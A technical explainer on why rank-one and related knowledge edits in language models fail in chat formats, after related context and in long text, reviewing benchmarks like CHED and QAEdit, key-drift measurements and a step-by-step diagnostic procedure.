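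The remedy also requires whoever runs the model to recognise prompts that begin with an affected subject and insert irrelevant text before them for as long as the edit is in use. If such a prompt is left unmodified, the edit still fails in most cases.

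## Testing an edit in chat format, after conversation and in long text

Few real prompts begin with the subject. In a chat interface, the subject usually comes after a template, a system message and earlier turns, all of which can change the test-time key. Standard test prompts include none of this text, so an edit can score above 95% on them and still fail in a conversation.

Such a failure may mean that the key moved, but the conversation may also have brought back the old answer in some other way, or the scoring may have rejected an acceptable reply. A useful test separates these causes.

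### A test plan

The plan starts from the edit prompt and adds one kind of text at a time.

| Condition | Example | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | |
| Chat template | The same words as the start of the assistant's reply | Bare prompt |
| Question in chat | The user asks which city the Space Needle is in | Chat template |
| Instruction | A system message asks for short answers | Question in chat |
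| Unrelated turns | The user has been asking about baking bread | Question in chat |
| Related turns | The user has been asking about Pike Place Market in Seattle | Unrelated turns |
| Long passage | Several thousand tokens of text come before the question | Shorter passages of the same kind |

Related and unrelated text should have the same length, so that the subject is at the same position in both. Otherwise, position could explain a difference that seems to come from content.

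The edit prompt is an unfinished sentence, which does not fit naturally into a chat. Using it to open the assistant's reply keeps the wording, but the subject may then follow a line break. The GPT-2 and Llama 3 tokenisers encode a word differently depending on whether a space precedes it. If the subject is a single token, the chat template can therefore change the token at which the editor reads the key.

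Testing an edit with a question in the user's message is closer to real use, but the model often repeats the subject in its reply. Each mention has its own key and its own edit share, so the edit may apply more strongly at one mention than at another.

Each condition needs two scores. The first is the difference in log-probability between "Paris" and "Seattle", which shows how close the answer is to changing. The second is whether the generated text gives the new answer, the old one, both or neither.

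These scores can differ widely. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested MEND, an editor that trains a second network to predict weight changes. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 51.5% of facts, which is about chance level, but only 1.8% of the generated texts contained the new answer without the old one.

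Matching strings in generated text can also give the wrong result. Park and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the first 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one. One of their examples of a failed edit changes Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The edited model answers "Dutch" and adds that he has a good understanding of French, which is consistent with the edit. A human or a second model has to judge such cases.

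Testers should also run every prompt on the unedited model. If it fails to produce "Seattle" after a long passage, the edited model's failure to produce "Paris" there may have nothing to do with the edit. If it already outputs "Paris" because the conversation mentioned Paris, the same output from the edited model is weaker evidence that the edit worked.

### How CHED builds its preceding sentences

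Park and colleagues built the benchmark CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset), which places a sentence before the edit prompt. They started from CounterFact and used the knowledge graph Wikidata to find the names directly linked to each edit's subject, old object and new object, which they call hop words.

For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the hop words include "Magic Johnson" for the subject, "FIBA" for the old object and "football" for the new one. For each subject or object, the researchers took the ten hop words that were rarest in the whole collection and kept the five closest in meaning to that subject or object.

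GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each hop word. The sentence had to lead into the edit prompt without naming the subject or either object. This produced 314,385 sentences for 21,782 facts. A second set of 326,730 sentences names the subject, the old object or the new object.

CHED's sentences are deliberately difficult. Park and colleagues compared six ways of choosing hop words and kept the one that reduced edit success most when the words were related to the old object. In a trial with MEMIT, sentences with rare words of this kind lowered success from 90.9% to 72.7%, and sentences with common ones lowered it to 88.0%. CHED is therefore a poor estimate of how often an edit fails in an average conversation.

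Some of the sentences are also odd introductions. For example, one edit changes the origin of the band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia, and one of its sentences is about the car industry in Changchun, a Chinese city that Wikidata links to Birmingham. GPT-4o mini rated the sentences' coherence 3.4 out of 5 on average.

### Edit success after a related sentence

The main test covered 1,000 edits per editor and used no chat template, although the two main models are instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of successes under the 50-token rule.

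| Preceding sentence | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | Mistral-7B-Instruct, unedited | Mistral-7B-Instruct, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 1.0 | 86.5 |
| Names the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 0.9 | 80.1 |
| Names the old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 0.3 | 50.5 |
| Names the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| Hop word for the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 1.1 | 78.0 |
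| Hop word for the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 1.1 | 71.0 |
| Hop word for the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 11.7 | 81.6 |

Naming the old object roughly halves success on Llama 3. Part of this drop may come from the scoring rule, because a model is more likely to mention basketball again when the text is already about basketball. The hop-word rows are better evidence, since those sentences don't name the old object.

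When the preceding sentence names the new object (fourth row), the edit raises Llama 3's success rate by 53.5 points, compared with 89.6 when there is no preceding sentence. The edited model succeeds slightly more often with the sentence than without it (93.6% versus 90.9%), but the unedited model already succeeds on 40.1% of the prompts that include it.

FT-M, an editor that fine-tunes one layer on the new answer, is also less successful after related sentences. With hop words for the old object, its success fell from 73.7% to 63.7% on Llama 3 and from 55.3% to 36.9% on Mistral. FT-M never computes a subject key, so this weakness isn't limited to editors that do, such as ROME and MEMIT. But the fine-tuned layer receives different inputs when the context changes, so the comparison doesn't rule out shifted keys as a cause.

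EMMET, the batch version of ROME, was the least affected by context. On Llama 3, its score fell only from 94.2% to 90.5% with the same hop words. But it also lowered the model's average score on five general tests from 49.9 to 7.4. An edit that affects almost every input will still work when the context changes, so success in conversation means little unless unrelated facts are tested too.

Park and colleagues compared hidden states, rather than keys, at the last subject token after 15 different sentences per fact. They found that MEMIT edits increased the distances between these states, especially in later layers. Unequal edit shares would have this effect, but the later layers could also be magnifying differences that existed before the edit.

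### CHED in a chat template

Another test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared two arrangements of the same text. In the first, the preceding sentence runs straight into the edit prompt, as in the main test. In the second, the preceding sentence is the user's whole message and the edit prompt opens the assistant's reply. For example, the user remarks on the design of a new iPhone case without asking a question, and the model completes a reply that begins "Tim Cook is employed by".

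The table shows the success of MEMIT edits in per cent. Three sets of random sentences serve as a control.

| Preceding sentence | No template | Chat template | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop word for the subject | 89.6 | 85.0 | 4.6 |
| Hop word for the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 | 12.6 |
| Hop word for the new object | 88.7 | 85.4 | 3.3 |
| Random sentence | 92.4 to 94.6 | 87.4 to 89.7 | 3.7 to 5.4 |

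These figures are higher than those in the main test because scoring stops after 10 tokens instead of 50. With hop words for the old object and no template, 13.5% of edits fail within 10 tokens and 27.3% within 50. If the edits are the same, about half of the failures in the main test may be cases where the model gives the new answer first and mentions the old one later.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the template because it has no condition with the template and no preceding sentence. The closest condition uses random preceding sentences, where moving the text into a template causes a drop of about 5 points. Hop words for the old object cause a further drop of roughly 8 points, while the other hop words cause no further drop.

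In the template, by contrast, the new answer's average probability fell by almost the same amount in both conditions, from 70.6% to 63.9% with hop words for the old object and from 78.0% to 71.8% with the matching set of random sentences. The extra failures in generated text may therefore come from facts that were already near the threshold, or from replies that give the new answer and then mention the old one.

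Park and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models attend more to what users write. A shifted key could also explain the general drop of about 5 points, since the subject follows role markers, which were not in the prefix set. Without the keys, we can't tell these explanations apart.

### Attention to the related words

A related sentence could undo an edit without moving the key. Before the model answers, its last token can attend directly to "iPhone", which makes "Apple" more likely whatever the edit did at "Cook". In one example that Park and colleagues traced, "iPhone" received the most attention and "Apple" gradually emerged as the answer in the later layers.

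To see how common this is, they averaged the last token's attention over all layers and heads, then counted how often the hop word received more attention than any other word in the preceding sentence. This would happen about 21% of the time by chance. The table shows the percentages for Llama 3.

| Word | Unedited, no template | Unedited, chat template | MEMIT, no template | MEMIT, chat template |
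|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop word for the subject | 54.9 | 62.4 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Hop word for the old object | 61.8 | 68.9 | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Hop word for the new object | 67.1 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| Random word | 40.6 | 53.7 | 44.7 | 60.8 |

Attention to these words is higher in the chat template, where edits fail more often. But hop words for the new object receive the most attention and do the least harm, so the amount of attention alone doesn't predict failure, and what the word suggests must matter too.

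Direct attention explains this more easily than key drift does. In this experiment MEMIT edited only the fourth layer of Llama 3, so the preceding sentence could influence the key only through attention in the first four layers. Layers this early probably do not distinguish a word linked to Birmingham from one linked to Philadelphia. Drift is still a plausible explanation for the smaller loss that occurs with any preceding text.

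The attention figures are still only a correlation. A simple experiment would test more directly whether key drift causes the edit to fail, by putting the related words after the subject, as in "The Space Needle, which I saw after Pike Place Market, is in the city of". Text after the subject can't change the key in these models. If the edit failed as often as when the same words came first, key drift would not be necessary for the failure.

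### Task instructions and the choice of score

Wording and scoring often change together when researchers move from an editing benchmark to ordinary question answering. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two changes in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and tested single edits to Llama-3-8B on 3,000 of the questions.

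The instruction condition puts "Please answer the question:" before the question, labels the question "Q:" and ends with "A:". The prompt is plain text, not a chat template. ROME here means the version that uses averaged keys throughout. All scores are percentages.

| Scoring | ROME, question only | ROME, with instruction | MEMIT, question only | MEMIT, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, with the correct earlier tokens supplied | 98.5 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 90.7 |
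| Matching tokens, model's own output | 96.7 | 85.1 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| Judged by GPT-4o mini, cut to the length of the right answer | 95.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 70.4 |
| Judged by GPT-4o mini, model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

The first row shows the effect of the instruction alone, which lowers the score by between 5 and 6 points under the scoring that editing papers commonly use. That scoring understates the loss because the model is given the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if it would have got them wrong. When the model continues from its own output and a judge marks the whole answer, the same instruction lowers the score by about 17 points for ROME and 18 for MEMIT.

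In the last row, the instruction helps because it makes the edited model more likely to stop in time. Without it, the model often gives the right answer and then repeats it or adds false information, which the judge marks as wrong. For ROME without an instruction, letting the model decide when to stop lowers the score by 47.6 points, far more than the instruction lowers it in any row.

The absolute values need some caution. Yang and colleagues report 69.1% for ROME on QAEdit in their main comparison, apparently under the same conditions that give 55.6% here. The gap is too large to be sampling error with 3,000 questions, and its cause isn't clear.

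They did not measure keys either. The new prompt adds an instruction before the subject and "A:" after the question, and only the instruction can move the key. Testing each addition separately would show which one matters.

### Editing with the chat template

An editor can include the template while making the edit as well as at test time. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, treat this as one of four design choices for unstructured editing, where the new knowledge is a passage of text rather than a single object.

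They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AdaLoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers. For each test, the table lists similarity in meaning and then overlap in wording, each scored out of 100. Answers to questions about the new passage are compared with the intended answer, and answers to locality questions are compared with the model's own answer before the edit.

| Model | Original question | Rewording | Locality |
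|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.0 / 15.7 | 40.2 / 5.5 | 100 / 100 |
| Edited without the template | 89.3 / 95.1 | 48.4 / 33.1 | 76.0 / 40.8 |
| Edited with the template | 100 / 100 | 82.6 / 75.2 | 77.2 / 36.6 |

The gain is largest on rewordings, where the edit without the template scores hardly higher than the unedited model on similarity in meaning. Locality changes little. The paper also reports a large gain for ordinary fine-tuning, but all eight figures for fine-tuning without the template are identical to the paper's AlphaEdit figures for another model and dataset. This is probably a copying error, so the AdaLoRA comparison is more reliable.

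Xiong and colleagues suggest that the template makes the input more like the model's training data. The paper doesn't specify the format of the test questions in each condition, so the gain could instead come from editing and testing in the same format. They didn't measure keys, and the comparison doesn't include ROME or MEMIT. The result makes the template worth trying with those editors, but the gain may not be the same size.

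### Dialogue, doubt and longer passages on Llama 2

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) contains the widest range of conversational tests. The tests used the chat versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest.

In the first experiment, GPT-4 played a user who talked to an edited 7B model about topics close to the edited fact without revealing the new answer. Each of 50 conversations followed one MEMIT edit that had succeeded on its own prompt. The model went back to the old answer in 38% of them and denied the new answer without settling on either in another 22%. With only 50 conversations, the true reversion rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%.

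The second experiment used fixed prompts. Its related passages came from the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed. The table shows the percentage of the 7B model's outputs that contained the new or the old answer after a CounterFact edit.

| Prompt | ROME, new | ROME, old | MEMIT, new | MEMIT, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt alone | 99.9 | | 99.9 | |
| After the subject's profile | 55.7 | 26.3 | 81.2 | 14.5 |
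| After an unrelated profile and the subject's | 51.7 | 20.8 | 79.9 | 12.0 |
| After a dialogue about the subject | 56.7 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 9.7 |
| After the same dialogue with unrelated turns | 58.1 | 18.0 | 80.5 | 8.3 |
| Pronoun for the subject, after its profile | 21.3 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| User doubts the answer | 16.9 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 33.9 |

Most of the loss in success occurred when the input included text about the subject. Adding an unrelated profile or unrelated turns changed success by at most four points, so length was not the main problem. No condition used unrelated text alone, which would have tested more clearly whether distance from the start of the input matters.

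After a profile, MEMIT lost about 19 points and ROME about 44. This gap is much larger than the one between them on ordinary rewordings, and the reason isn't clear from the experiment.

The pronoun prompts use "it" in place of the subject's name when asking for its location, so the question contains no subject token for the edit to act on. The edit can work only through an earlier mention of the name in the profile, and the model has to connect the pronoun with that mention. These prompts therefore don't test the effect of a shifted key at the end of a long text.

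The low scores for ROME and MEMIT under doubt may mostly show that Llama 2 changes its answer when users contradict it. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone, uses no subject key, yet it fell from 99.7% to 1.3% under doubt. One of the two doubting prompts rejects the model's answer and suggests the old one, so the old answer is already in the conversation. Raising the same doubts with an unedited model about true facts would help to separate this effect from any drift in the subject key.

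The old answer also does not always return when an edit fails. On zsRE, ROME's success after a dialogue was 15.1%, but the old answer appeared in only 0.8% of outputs, so at least 84% contained neither the new answer nor the old one. The edited model may have continued the dialogue without answering the question, which is another reason to run the unedited model on the same prompts. Ma and colleagues scored outputs in these experiments and did not compare keys.

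### Recent models used as chatbots

Edits work better in newer models on at least one kind of task. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, applied older editors to recent models and asked complex questions in an ordinary chat. The models used the edited fact correctly in a high proportion of cases, without special prompts. This held across several models and editors, and more capable models generalised better.

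Earlier tests usually gave the model an unfinished sentence, such as one about the position held by a person's father, and scored the next few tokens. The model had to combine two facts without writing either down. In a chat, it can first state the edited fact and then use it. Ye and colleagues call this compositional generalisation.

For this to work, the edit must have still taken effect inside the chat template in those cases. The template alone evidently doesn't always move the key too far for the edit to work, though this result doesn't show how far the key moved. The result is also compatible with the CHED failures, because a complex question differs from a preceding sentence chosen to suggest the old answer.

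Models that write out their reasoning also need different scoring. A window of 10 or 50 tokens may end before the answer begins. The model may write "Seattle" in its reasoning only to reject it, and a string match would count that as a failure. The test should therefore score the reasoning and the final answer separately, and record every mention of the subject, since the edit can act at each one.

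Ye and colleagues also found a problem that testing only the edited fact would not reveal. When they asked MEMIT-edited Llama, Mistral and Qwen models about a different property of the edited subject, the models favoured the edit's new object over the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases. When they asked about the same property of another subject, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases.

Questions about the Space Needle's city and its architect can share the same key, so an edit to the city can also change the answer about the architect. A chat test of the edit should also ask who designed the tower, in case the model answers "Paris". Key drift can't cause such failures, because they occur when the prompt does trigger the correction.

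## Measuring how far the key moved and whether that explains the failure

Anyone with access to an edited model's weights can record the key on a failing prompt and compute how much of the correction applies to it. That amount alone doesn't explain the failure. A diagnosis requires an experiment that changes the key, but the experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-J only compared key similarity with edit success.

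### Renamed subjects, shuffled subjects and long text

Yan and colleagues compared keys for 100 CounterFact facts in layer 5 of Llama 2 7B. They altered the prompts in three ways:

- Other names. GPT-4o mini wrote ten alternative names for each subject. "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia" is an example of this kind of change.
- Shuffled tokens. The subject's tokens appear in a random order, so "Slovenia", which splits into "Sloven" and "ia", can become "ia Sloven".
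- Long text. The prompt comes with a random passage of 512 tokens from WikiText-103. The passage must precede the subject, since later text can't change the key.

They divided each whitened similarity by the original key's similarity to itself. This gives an edit share, except that the reference seems to be the key in the edit prompt rather than an average over a set of prefixes. Other names and shuffled tokens mostly reduced the share below 0.4, sometimes to the level of randomly chosen keys. With long text, the share was between 0.2 and 0.9.

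The success rates come from a separate set of 400 facts, and an edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. Yan and colleagues split the altered prompts in half to train and test a repair method. Unrepaired editors scored about the same on both halves, and the table gives the scores on the first half, in per cent.

| Model | Editor | Edit prompt | Other names | Shuffled tokens | Long text |
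|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 61.0 | 13.0 | 89.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 73.3 | 30.0 | 92.3 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 99.9 | 71.1 | 14.6 | 94.6 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 84.0 | 29.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | ROME | 99.6 | 63.2 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.9 | 31.4 | 97.6 |

MEMIT did better than ROME on every kind of altered prompt, but it also preserved fewer unrelated facts (91.2% against 96.1% on Llama 2).

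The shares and the success rates were measured on different facts, so we can't tell whether the prompts with the lowest shares are the ones that failed. Across groups, the two measures are only loosely related. Renamed and shuffled subjects had similar ranges of shares in Llama 2, but ROME succeeded on 61% of renamed subjects and 13% of shuffled ones. If most renamed subjects have shares below 0.4 and 61% of the edits succeed, some edits must succeed at shares below 0.4.

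The fit may be loose partly because of where the key is read. Suppose an editor changes a fact about the "United States" and a user writes "United States of America". The last subject token is now "America", whose key may have little in common with k*. But "States" still has the same key if the text before it is unchanged. The edited layer adds the correction there, and later attention can carry it to the end of the prompt. A share measured only at "America" would leave out this correction.

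### A new name is different from a new context

When the same tokens appear after different text, the prompt still contains the token where the editor read the key, and a broader set of prefixes could in principle have covered the new context.

Using another name for the subject can change the token from which the key is computed. For an edit about "Myanmar" to work for "Burma", the model has to produce similar keys for two unrelated spellings by layer 5, but it may only represent that they name the same country in later layers. Choosing different prefixes when estimating the key would not help, because every prefixed text still ends in "Myanmar". The editor would also need a key for "Burma".

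"Republic of Slovenia" counts as an alternative name for "Slovenia", but it keeps the original final tokens and only adds words before them. An average over all alternative names therefore combines cases where only the preceding context changes with cases where the final tokens change. In Yan and colleagues' plot of the keys for "Slovenia", some alternative names lie close to the original and others far away, as one would expect from such a mixture.

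Results on shuffled subjects are harder to interpret as failures. Yan and colleagues include shuffling to show how token order affects the key, not as a change that preserves meaning. "ia Sloven" doesn't clearly name anything, so it isn't obvious that a good edit should work on such a prompt. If an unedited model no longer answers "Europe" for "ia Sloven", it has failed to identify the subject too.

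### Why long text moves the key but breaks few edits

With long text, the subject keeps its tokens and their order, which preserves much of the key. The answer can also change without the full correction. In the earlier example with a full correction of 9, the threshold was a share of one third, and most of the range from 0.2 to 0.9 lies above it. The passages are also unrelated to the fact, so they aren't especially likely to strengthen the old answer.

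On this account, the 10% of edits that ROME loses in Llama 2 would be those with an unusually low share or an unusually high threshold. Confirming this would take data on individual facts rather than the published ranges.

Results on zsRE suggest that the threshold matters at least as much as the distance moved. Long text lowered ROME's success there from 92.1% to 68.2% in Llama 2, and by 20 to 22 points in Mistral and Qwen2. The passages came from the same corpus, so the keys probably moved about as far as they did on CounterFact. More of the zsRE edits must have been ones that failed after only a small movement of the key.

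The tests also used short passages. A passage of 512 tokens is about a page, shorter than many current conversations and documents. The passages are all English encyclopedia prose, so the range of 0.2 to 0.9 shouldn't be assumed to hold for other languages, code or chat templates. Measuring those settings requires running the same procedure on different text.

### Unrelated words with a similar key

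An edit can also reach text that it should leave alone, when an unrelated word has a key close to the subject's. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of WikiText-103 for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. They removed matches that shared the subject's token and kept the ten closest for each subject. These are some of the closest matches, with their whitened similarity before any division:

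| Edited subject | Text that ends at the similar key | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Emmitt Smith | a list of baseball pitchers ending in "Tom Glavine" | 8,469.9 |
| East China Normal University | a location in "Gongxian County" | 6,798.2 |
| Michael Jordan | a sentence about career assists, then "Kobe" | 3,898.8 |
| BMW Z3 | a rally report ending in "The Toyota Celica" | 3,570.2 |

The paper treats scores above 2,500 as very high, but calculating an edit share also requires the subject's similarity to itself. If C is an average over reference keys and these subjects have average whitened length, that similarity would be 11,008, the number of components in each Llama 2 7B key. The shares would then be about 0.77 for Glavine, 0.35 for "Kobe" and 0.23 for a score of 2,500. They would be smaller if the subject keys had above-average whitened length.

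A share of 0.77 could easily change an answer about Tom Glavine. The "Kobe" case is less clear. Yan and colleagues present it as a collision with Kobe Bryant, but the matching text stops before "Bryant", where the last subject token falls in a question that uses his full name.

The search also picks out only the most similar keys. Ten tokens out of 80 million can have keys very similar to the subject's while nearly all the others have almost no similarity to it, which would be compatible with ROME's locality of 96.1% in the same model. Near-collisions are a real risk for particular pairs of subjects, but the search doesn't measure how often they damage an answer.

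### Key similarity by layer in GPT-J

The distance a key moves also depends on the layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured this in GPT-J with MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require chaining two or more facts. For the first 500 items, they compared the subject's key in the original edit prompt with its key in a reworded prompt at each layer from 5 to 25.

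The average cosine fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Two keys of equal length are 63% of that length apart at a cosine of 0.80 and a full length apart at 0.50. Edits at later layers also generalised worse. The MQuAKE columns show accuracy on reworded questions about the edited fact, split by whether that fact is the first or second step of a longer question. All scores are percentages.

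| Edited layer | MQuAKE, first-step fact | MQuAKE, second-step fact | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 97.0 | 92.5 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 94.0 | 73.0 |

Similarity declines at a steady pace, but accuracy drops much faster after layer 10. The threshold effect would produce this pattern.

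He et al. conclude that diverging keys are only part of the cause of the loss, but the correlation doesn't establish even that. Similarity and generalisation both change with depth, but so do other factors. An edit at layer 20 leaves fewer layers in which attention can carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. It also does more harm in other ways. Efficacy on the edit prompt fell by six points, even though the key there should be close to k*, and the edited model's text became more repetitive.

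The cosine ignores C, which differs from layer to layer, so a cosine of 0.50 at layer 25 could correspond to a larger edit share than 0.80 at layer 5. Reporting the average cosine between unrelated subjects at each layer would also help, because 0.50 means little if random pairs at that layer average 0.45.

The reworded prompts may also mix changes of context with changes of name. In one of the paper's examples, "The tallest building in the world is" becomes "Which building is the tallest in the world?", which rearranges the subject itself. In another, only the text around the subject "Burj Khalifa" changes. He and colleagues also put a list of solved examples before each question in the accuracy tests. If they measured the keys without this list, those keys differed from the ones in the accuracy tests.

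Two further analyses would strengthen the evidence. One would compare facts within a single layer, where those that fail after rewording should have lower edit shares than those that succeed. The other would put the original key back into the reworded prompt, which should restore the new answer if drift is the cause.

### Diagnosing a failed edit

The following checks start with the one that takes the least work. They apply when ROME has edited one layer and the model still gives the old answer to a prompt.

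1. Check the token span. Print the tokens of the failing prompt and find the last token of the subject. Compare it with the token at which the editor read k*. A line break or a missing space can change how the subject splits, and editing code can select the wrong position if the subject occurs twice. If the subject isn't in the prompt, there is no test-time key to repair.

2. Compare the text before the subject. List the tokens of the failing prompt and of a prompt that works, from the start of the text up to the last subject token. If the two lists are identical, so are the keys, apart from rounding. The failure must then have another cause, such as the form of the question. Words after the subject don't matter for this check.

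3. Compute β. Record the input to the edited matrix, and divide its whitened similarity to k* by that of k* to itself. Do this at every token of the prompt, since the correction may act at an earlier mention of the subject or at part of a longer name. Compute β on the edit prompt as well. The bare key isn't the average key, so even a successful prompt rarely has a share of exactly 1.

4. Substitute k* for k′. Run the failing prompt again, but replace the input to the edited matrix with k* at the last subject token. The layer then returns v* exactly, and the later layers process it as usual. See whether the new answer returns.

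The substitution works like the restoration step of causal tracing, but on a single vector. Besides making up the shortfall in the correction, it also removes Wk′, the layer's ordinary output for this prompt. A more careful version keeps k′ and adds only the missing part of the correction, (1 − β)(v* − Wk*), to the layer's output. If both versions bring back "Paris", the missing correction is enough to explain the recovery.

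Two controls guard against a misleading result. First, substituting k* in the unedited model should still give "Seattle", because the original matrix returns its old value for that key. Second, if the shifted key is enough to break the edit, putting the failing prompt's key into a prompt where the edit works should make it fail there too.

With MEMIT, the substitution has to start in the lowest edited layer and use that layer's own subject key. Restoring the correction there changes the input to the next layers, so their keys may move back without being replaced. The editor should measure those keys again before replacing any of them.

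The experiment that added an editing prefix at test time is close to this test, but it changed the whole input rather than only the key vector. It could show that the text before the subject mattered, but not whether it mattered because it changed the key, which a substitution can test.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the full correction adds 4 to the score of "Paris" relative to "Seattle" on every prompt. The numbers are invented and use the straight-line approximation from earlier. The second column shows how far "Seattle" leads in the unedited model.

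| Text before the question | Lead of "Seattle" without the edit | β | Result with k′ | Result with k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template and a talk about bread | 3.0 | 0.60 | "Seattle" by 0.6 | "Paris" by 1.0 |
| Passage about Pike Place Market | 5.0 | 0.95 | "Seattle" by 1.2 | "Seattle" by 1.0 |
| Page from a travel guide | 3.5 | 0.80 | "Seattle" by 0.3 | "Paris" by 0.5 |

In the chat about bread, the edit fails because the key has moved, which removes 40% of the correction. The conversation has not strengthened the old answer, since the unedited model favours "Seattle" no more in the chat than on the bare prompt. Restoring the key to k* makes the edit work again.

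After the passage about Pike Place Market, the key has hardly moved. Replacing it recovers 0.2 of the score, too little to change the answer, so a better subject key would not help. The passage has made "Seattle" more likely in some other way, perhaps through direct attention from the end of the prompt, as in the tests with CHED. The next step would be to block attention from the last token to the passage and see whether the model answers "Paris" again.

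A successful substitution doesn't prove that drift is the only cause, as the travel guide shows. "Paris" would still have won by 0.2 with the shifted key and a lead of 3, and by 0.5 with the unshifted key and the larger lead. The edit fails only because both changes occur together. Every diagnosis should therefore include the old answer's lead in the unedited model, since a tester who looked only at the substitution would blame the key.

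### Drift caused by changed weights

So far the weights have stayed the same and the text has changed. The reverse also happens. A prompt that worked just after an edit can fail after a thousand later edits, although its text is identical. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an exact way to split the resulting change in a layer's output. If W₁ and k₁ are the layer's matrix and the prompt's key just after the edit, and W₂ and k₂ are the same quantities later, then

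W₂k₂ − W₁k₁ = (W₂ − W₁)k₁ + W₂(k₂ − k₁)

The first term on the right is the effect of the changed matrix on the old key, and the second is the effect of the changed key passed through the new matrix. Only the second term is key drift in the strict sense.

For a series of ROME edits in one layer, the second term is zero because the model computes the key before applying the edited matrix. If the thousandth ROME edit makes the first one fail on an unchanged prompt, the cause is either interference in the matrix or damage to later computation. Recomputing the subject key would give the same vector. With MEMIT, both terms can contribute above the lowest edited layer.

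To apply the split, an editor has to save the key when making the edit. Suppose the layer originally contributed 1.0 in the direction of the correction and now contributes 0.5, and passing the saved key through the new matrix gives 0.9. The changed matrix then accounts for a loss of 0.1 and the changed key for 0.4. However, the split depends on which change is counted first. If the new key gives 0.7 with the old matrix, counting the key first assigns 0.3 to the key and 0.2 to the matrix. The difference comes from the two changes acting together, so it is safer to report both orders.

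Wu's own measurements come from models that learned seven tasks in succession, not from fact editing. In one condition, training changed only a table of vectors that the model looks up for short sequences of tokens. All other weights stayed fixed, so any change in a later layer's output came from a change in its key. Internal representations of general mathematics text still moved by 26% of their size. When training instead updated a small set of added weights throughout the network on every task, the representations moved by 97%.

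Forgetting of earlier tasks correlated with drift on those tasks' inputs (rank correlation 0.85 in the main model and 0.71 in Llama 3 8B). Drift on general text did not correlate with forgetting in the same way. Anyone checking whether old facts are at risk should therefore measure keys on prompts about those facts rather than on a sample of Wikipedia.

For fact editing, the closest figures come from *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026), which studies how several institutions could compute AlphaEdit updates separately and merge them into one model. Its merging rule gives exactly the same result as editing all the facts together if every institution computes its keys in the same state of the model. Any gap between the two results therefore reflects, at least in part, how much the keys depend on other edits.

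They made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, divided among ten participants:

| Measure | Layers 13 to 17 | Layer 17 only |
|---|---|---|
| Relative difference between merged and joint updates | 0.4547 | 0.0176 |
| Relative difference in the key statistics | 0.1879 | 0.0063 |
| Gap in edit success, in percentage points | 2.41 | 0.10 or less |

When participants edited several layers, each one's edits to the lower layers changed the inputs from which it computed keys in the higher layers. Both differences grew from layer 13 to layer 17, as this explanation predicts. When participants edited only one layer, no lower-layer edits could change those inputs, and almost all of the difference disappeared. Sugawara and Okada attribute the small remainder to rounding, which depends on which prompts the model processes together.

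These numbers compare two ways of computing an update. They do not directly measure drift for individual facts or the keys that users' prompts produce afterwards. Part of the difference in key statistics could also come from the prefixes, since the researchers note that newly generated prefixes alone change these statistics by 9 to 12% between runs. The single-layer test used fixed prefixes. If the five-layer test did not, drift would account for less of the 0.1879 than it seems. Either way, a 45% difference in the update reduced edit success by only 2.4 points.

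Longer sequences of edits give a similar result. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time, using a version of MEMIT that takes every key from the unedited weights. By the end, prompts passed through four other edited layers before reaching layer 8, so the keys there can't have matched the stored ones exactly. The new answer was still the top prediction on 91.3% of CounterFact edit prompts, compared with 98.8% after the first 1,000 edits. Fewer than one edit in ten therefore failed on its own prompt, from drift and all other causes combined.

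Edits succeeded much less often on reworded prompts, but most of that gap was already present after 1,000 edits, when the success rate was 54.4%. By 10,000 edits it had fallen to 49.0%. If accumulating drift were the main problem, the rate should have fallen more over those 9,000 edits.

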